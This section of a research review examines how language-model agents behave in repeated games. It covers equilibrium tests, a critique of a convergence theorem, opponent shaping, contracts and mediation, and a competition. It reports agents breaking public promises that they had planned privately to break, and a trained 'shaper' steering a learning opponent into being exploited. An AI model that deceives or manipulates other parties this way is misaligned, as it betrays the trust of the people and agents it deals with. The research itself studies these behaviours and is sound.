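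The five games were the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, Promo, Samaritan and Lemons. In Promo, two firms choose between regular prices, a promotion and a price war. In Samaritan, one player decides whether to help another, who may work or shirk. In Lemons, a seller chooses the quality of a product and a buyer decides whether to buy it. Each pair played at least 200 rounds, and after each round from then on, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Kang ran every combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

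The first measure counted any round in which the players' actions matched either a stage-game equilibrium or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three rules scored 100% in every game, except that choosing directly scored 0% in Lemons. This test is easy to pass because, in the Prisoner's Dilemma for example, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count.

For the second measure, the prompt described one cooperative strategy for each game and suggested the opponent might well follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the strategy was to cooperate, punish a defection for three rounds and then forgive. Agents that chose directly or predicted first scored 0% in all five games, while those using the sampling rule scored 99.5% or 100%. Kang then repeated the test without telling the agents the payoffs, so each had to learn them from its own noisy rewards.

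| Game | Known payoffs, sampling | Unknown payoffs, direct choice | Unknown payoffs, predicting first | Unknown payoffs, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promo | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they fit the theory. An agent that looks only one move ahead finds some equilibrium but can't sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards and punishments.

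However, the prompt gave the sampling agents the cooperative strategy, so they didn't have to discover it. Kang therefore describes the experiment as a test of whether agents can carry out such a strategy once they have favourable beliefs. Both players were also copies of one model with matching instructions, so they began with much of the agreement that the theory is supposed to explain. A harder test would pair agents from different companies and give them different lists of hypotheses.

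The experiment also can't show that sampling made the difference, because only the third rule came with a program that simulated future rounds. An agent that always chose the most likely hypothesis and ran the same simulations might have done just as well.

### The Reflective Hypothetical Mind's theorem

Liu and colleagues give a convergence theorem for the Reflective Hypothetical Mind. They assume that the opponent's moves come from a fixed distribution, that the true model of the opponent is among the possible hypotheses, and that the updates from reflection are bounded and unbiased. From these assumptions, they conclude that the agent's policy almost surely converges to a Nash equilibrium and that its regret falls to zero.

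Even if the proof were sound, "Nash equilibrium" would be the wrong name for the result. The policy in the theorem is a best response to a fixed opponent, but in an equilibrium the opponent must also be playing a best response to the agent. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, the agent should learn to always play Paper, but this is not an equilibrium because the opponent would gain by switching to Scissors.

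Of the 16 opponents that Liu and colleagues list across their four games, only five meet the first assumption by making the same move in every round regardless of the history: always-defect, always-B, and the three that play only Rock, only Paper or only Scissors. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because its next move depends on the agent's last one. If one applied the theorem to tit-for-tat anyway, it would predict that the agent defects forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the policy it describes maximises the payoff of a single round. Liu and colleagues report that their agent returned to cooperation against tit-for-tat, so the theorem can't explain that result.

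The second assumption hides a practical problem, because a language model may never write down a hypothesis that is possible in principle. This was GPT-4o's main difficulty with several of the Rock-Paper-Scissors bots.

The proof also has gaps even when all three assumptions hold. It relies on every hypothesis value settling at a fixed number, but the agent's learning rate is always 0.3. A hypothesis that is right 80% of the time has an average value of 0.6. From there, one correct prediction raises the value to 0.72 and one wrong prediction lowers it to 0.12, and it keeps moving however long the game lasts. The values settle only if the predictions are eventually all right or all wrong. The standard results that Liu and colleagues invoke generally need a learning rate that shrinks over time. With a rate of 1/*n* after the *n*th prediction, for example, the value would be a plain average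 and would approach 0.6.

The next step, the claim that the true hypothesis ends up with the highest value, would fail even with a shrinking rate. Suppose the opponent plays Rock 40% of the time, Scissors 35% and Paper 25%. The best response is Rock, which earns an average of 0.10 points a round, while Paper earns 0.05. A false hypothesis that the opponent plays Rock 90% of the time would recommend Paper. Yet it always receives the same score as the true hypothesis, because both predict Rock in every round and the agent scores only the predicted move. A method that scored the probabilities, as Bayes' rule does, would soon distinguish them.

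Regret also does not fall to zero against an opponent that randomises, because Liu and colleagues compare each move with the best reply to what the opponent actually played. If the opponent plays Rock 80% of the time and Scissors 20%, the agent's best strategy is to always play Paper. Each time Scissors appears, the agent loses a point when Rock would have won one, so its regret is 2 in those rounds. Its regret therefore averages 0.4 per round however long the game lasts, even though it is playing optimally.

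The conclusion is justified only for an opponent whose moves are fully predictable and don't depend on the agent's. If the language model writes a correct hypothesis about such an opponent, its value climbs toward 1, and an agent that plays the best reply to each prediction has no regret. Always Rock is such an opponent. So is the player that cycles through Rock, Paper and Scissors, although its changing moves break the theorem's first assumption. Another Reflective Hypothetical Mind is not, because it would revise its policy in response to the agent's moves. Liu and colleagues don't test that match.

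## Does modelling the other player lead to cooperation or exploitation?

Modelling the other player can lead to cooperation or exploitation. An agent that models its opponent well can predict when the opponent will return cooperation and when it will let a defection go unpunished. Language models have exploited opponents that did not retaliate and cooperated with those that did. They cooperated most when researchers changed the rules so that defecting no longer gave them an advantage.

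### Why retaliation matters

Suppose an agent knows that its opponent will cooperate until somebody defects, but not what it will do after that. The opponent plays grim trigger with probability *q* and otherwise always cooperates, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. With the payoffs that Liu and colleagues used, cooperating with a known grim-trigger player pays if δ is at least ½. The chance of facing always-cooperate makes defection more tempting, because the agent could then earn 10 points in every round instead of 6. Cooperating throughout is at least as good as defecting throughout when

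*q*δ ≥ ½.

If δ is 0.8, the agent should cooperate only if it thinks the opponent is at least 62.5% likely to be playing grim trigger. As it gets better at telling grim trigger from always-cooperate, it should cooperate more reliably with the first and exploit the second more often. Better opponent modelling therefore does not make a self-interested agent more cooperative in general. The agent can also use its model to influence the opponent's behaviour, as Hypothetical Minds seemed to do with its "corrective punishment".

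### Strategies written in advance

Models from 2024 were not very good at exploiting other players, even when researchers asked them to. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. In a second version, noise reversed each player's move 10% of the time.

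The table gives average points per round with the simplest of three prompts.

| Strategy and opponent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, noise | Claude | Claude, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |

GPT-4o's aggressive strategies outscored their cooperative opponents but earned almost a point less per round than cooperative strategies did against each other. Most of the cooperative strategies resembled tit-for-tat, so they retaliated.

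With another prompt, the models criticised and rewrote their strategies. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies then earned 2.57 against cooperative ones. Willis and colleagues see a danger in making aggression more viable. But the cooperative opponents' score also rose, from 1.55 to 2.53, because the aggressive strategies now cooperated more.

Noise hurt Claude's cooperative strategies the most, and they scored lower than two tit-for-tat players would. With this much noise, two tit-for-tat players would average about 2.25 points, because each accidental defection leads to more. Two players that always meant to cooperate would average 2.89.

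The researchers also simulated populations of 12 players in which high earners gradually replaced low earners until only one attitude remained. The three attitudes started in equal numbers, so each would take over in a third of runs by chance. With the rewritten strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 19% of GPT-4o runs without noise and 28% with noise. For Claude, noise raised the share from 16% to 37%.

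Willis and colleagues suggest that noise lets players disguise aggression as accident. A simpler explanation is that noise made the attitudes earn nearly the same, so chance mattered more. With noise, every pairing of Claude's rewritten strategies averaged between 1.95 and 2.24 points, and 37% is close to the one-third expected by chance.

### Steering an opponent that learns

An agent can exploit its opponent far more thoroughly if it can influence what the opponent learns, a technique called *opponent shaping*. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Both players' weights changed as they played, unlike in most experiments with language-model agents.

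One copy was an ordinary learner. After every 20-round game, reinforcement learning adjusted its weights to raise its own score, as if the other player were a fixed part of the environment. The other copy, the shaper, played five such games in a row before each update, which aimed to raise its total score over all 100 rounds. A move in the first game could therefore raise that total by changing how the opponent played in the fourth. The shaper's prompt included the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome across the five games, so it could track changes in the opponent's play.

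After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average points per round.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

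In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects alone gets 4 points and the other gets 0, so the shaper was defecting in nearly every round while its opponent cooperated. The opponent could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut back its cooperation, then held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally cut it further. The opponent probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped defecting, so it had little chance to learn that defecting would earn it more points.

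In Chicken, two players drive toward each other and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. The shaper went straight so often early in training that the opponent learned to swerve.

The shaper helped its opponent when their interests were closer. In the Stag Hunt, two ordinary learners usually settled on hunting hare, which earns each player 1 point, although hunting stag together earns each 4. When one player was a shaper, both learned to hunt stag. In the last game in the table, the researchers raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. The shaper then taught its opponent to cooperate, even though the opponent could still gain in any single round by defecting.

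The same training method produced exploitation or cooperation depending on the shaper's rewards. But rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points was not enough for mutual cooperation, because it shifted the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. With that reward, cooperating is better for the shaper whatever the opponent does, so it has no reason to retaliate within a round.

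The shaper never writes down a hypothesis about its opponent, so an agent can exploit a learner without an explicit opponent model. But when the researchers gave an ordinary learner a richer record of play, with outcome counts for the current game only, both players still ended up defecting. They did not test separately whether the shaper needed its memory of earlier games, its longer-term reward or both.

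Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model, restricted it to one-word moves and tuned the shaper's training settings to each game and opponent. Their results raise concern mainly about models that continue training on their own interactions. The results don't show that an agent could steer a prompted opponent, whose weights stay fixed, in the same way.

### Promises and private plans

When players can talk, an agent can also influence its opponents through promises. *When Agents Lie* tested this with groups of five agents that played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action, and then chose its real action after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and these ratings became part of its prompt for the next round.

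The table shows how often agents broke their promises in groups that all used the same model.

| Game | Source of conflict | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Players split the bill equally, whatever they order | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catching too many fish leaves everyone with none | 74% | 54% | 10% |
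| Volunteer's Dilemma | One player must bear a cost for the rest | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | Players gain by keeping their own tokens | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort determines everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude, for example, never broke a promise in the Weakest Link but broke most of its promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

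An agent that breaks a promise may still be cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, which left each with 2 points. Llama agents broke their promises just as often, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which is the cooperative choice, and averaged 2.99 points.

Across all six games, about 79% of the broken promises matched a deviation the agent had already written in its private plan. The share was above 90% for all three models in the Diner's Dilemma and the public goods game. It was only 4.5% for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where a player may sincerely offer to volunteer, then change its mind after another player also offers.

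The researchers caution that a model's generated plan may not reveal its real reasoning. Their prompt may also have encouraged deception, because agents had to plan their action and their announcement separately.

### Did reflection make agents more honest?

In some games, agents kept far more of their promises after the first round. In others, they hardly changed or became less honest.

| Model and game | Broken promises, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 10 |
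|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 21% |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 52% | 10% |
| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Llama, public goods | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 33% |

These changes don't show what reflection contributed, because every agent rated the others after every round. Agents that didn't rate the others would have seen the same broken promises and might have adjusted in the same way.

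Greater honesty did not always bring more cooperation. In the public goods game, each player starts with 5 tokens, and each token contributed per player raises the group's average payoff by half a point. Claude agents averaged 6.07 points in the last round, so they were contributing about two tokens each. GPT agents averaged 5.03, so they were contributing almost nothing, and they had mostly stopped promising to contribute. Trust ratings can also rise without more cooperation. When one Claude agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four GPT agents, they all learned to say truthfully that they would order the expensive dish. Their average trust rating rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2 points.

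### Groups with different models

In the Diner's Dilemma, payoffs became very unequal when a group mixed Llama with another model. In every group below with a single minority agent, that agent announced first.

| Group | Minority's average payoff | Majority's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
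| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |

The researchers think that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. So if the others promise to order the cheap dish, Llama orders it too and helps pay for the expensive meals they order instead. When a lone Llama agent heard every other announcement first, its average fell to 0.23 with GPT agents and −0.10 with Claude agents.

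The gaps appeared in the first round, before any agent had seen another play, so they can't have come from learning about particular opponents. They lasted all ten rounds. After each round, Llama was shown who had broken their word, but only its trust ratings and short written assessments of the others carried over to the next round. These did not protect it.

The last row of the table does not fit this explanation. Everyone pays an equal share of the bill, so players' payoffs differ only by the value of their dishes, 10 for the expensive one and 5 for the cheap one. The averages imply that the three GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, which let the two Llama agents exploit them. But when GPT agents faced a single Llama agent that announced first, they almost always ordered the expensive dish. A model's behaviour in one group evidently does not reliably predict its behaviour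 in another.

The gaps were also much smaller in some games, including public goods and the Weakest Link.

### Changing the rules of the game

A designer can change the game agents play instead of relying on them to model one another well. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They tested six model configurations, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in every combination, and told each model to maximise its own points.

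- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get new partners every round but can see how those partners behaved recently. A fuller version also includes the records of the partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depends on who else has done so.
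- **Contracts:** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions.

Players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
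|---|---|---|
| Single round, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In a single round, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. The cooperation that Willis and colleagues found in models from 2024 is therefore a poor predictor of how newer models behave.

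Repetition greatly raised payoffs, but much of the gain disappeared when partners changed. Under the reputation rules, models defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had just defected. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. If others respond this way, a player gains little by cooperating to build a good reputation.

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that some rules are easier for models to understand than others. Contracts make the new incentives explicit, while reputation requires a player to interpret another player's history with others. The fuller record may have only added clutter.

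The best results came from the rules that require the least opponent modelling. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does, so neither has to predict the other.

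Contracts did not remove all inequality. In the mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Gemini could score above 1 because of the payments. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, and the published margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap, so their order is uncertain. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these versions of the rules. Reputation might work better if players could agree on what counts as good behaviour.

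The results after selection suggest that cooperative play can survive competition when opponents can retaliate. But the simulation only changed how common each of the six models was. It did not add a player trained to exploit the others, like the shaper, or an agent with a scaffold for modelling opponents.

### What a competition rewards

A large competition at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference did include agents with scaffolds. According to *MINDGAMES* (2026), 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds. One was a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players exchanged messages before each decision. The others were Colonel Blotto, the word game Codenames, and Secret Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to deceive the other players.

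The most successful teams often added explicit structure around the language model, but the rankings did not always reflect skill at modelling opponents, because many agents had trouble following the rules. In Secret Mafia, a small group of models made so many errors that an agent could rise in the rankings by surviving other players' mistakes. Codenames also partly rewarded avoiding illegal moves. The organisers consider the rankings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Colonel Blotto more reliable.

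Even without errors, the rating system may favour exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The competition used TrueSkill, which rates players by the order in which they finish, so three players who cooperate throughout tie. Tit-for-tat can never finish a two-player match ahead of its opponent, yet it won Axelrod's tournaments because he ranked strategies by total points. In the experiment by Willis and colleagues, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies finished ahead of cooperative opponents but earned less than cooperative strategies earned with each other. *MINDGAMES* also reports total rewards, which are the better measure of whether an agent can sustain cooperation.
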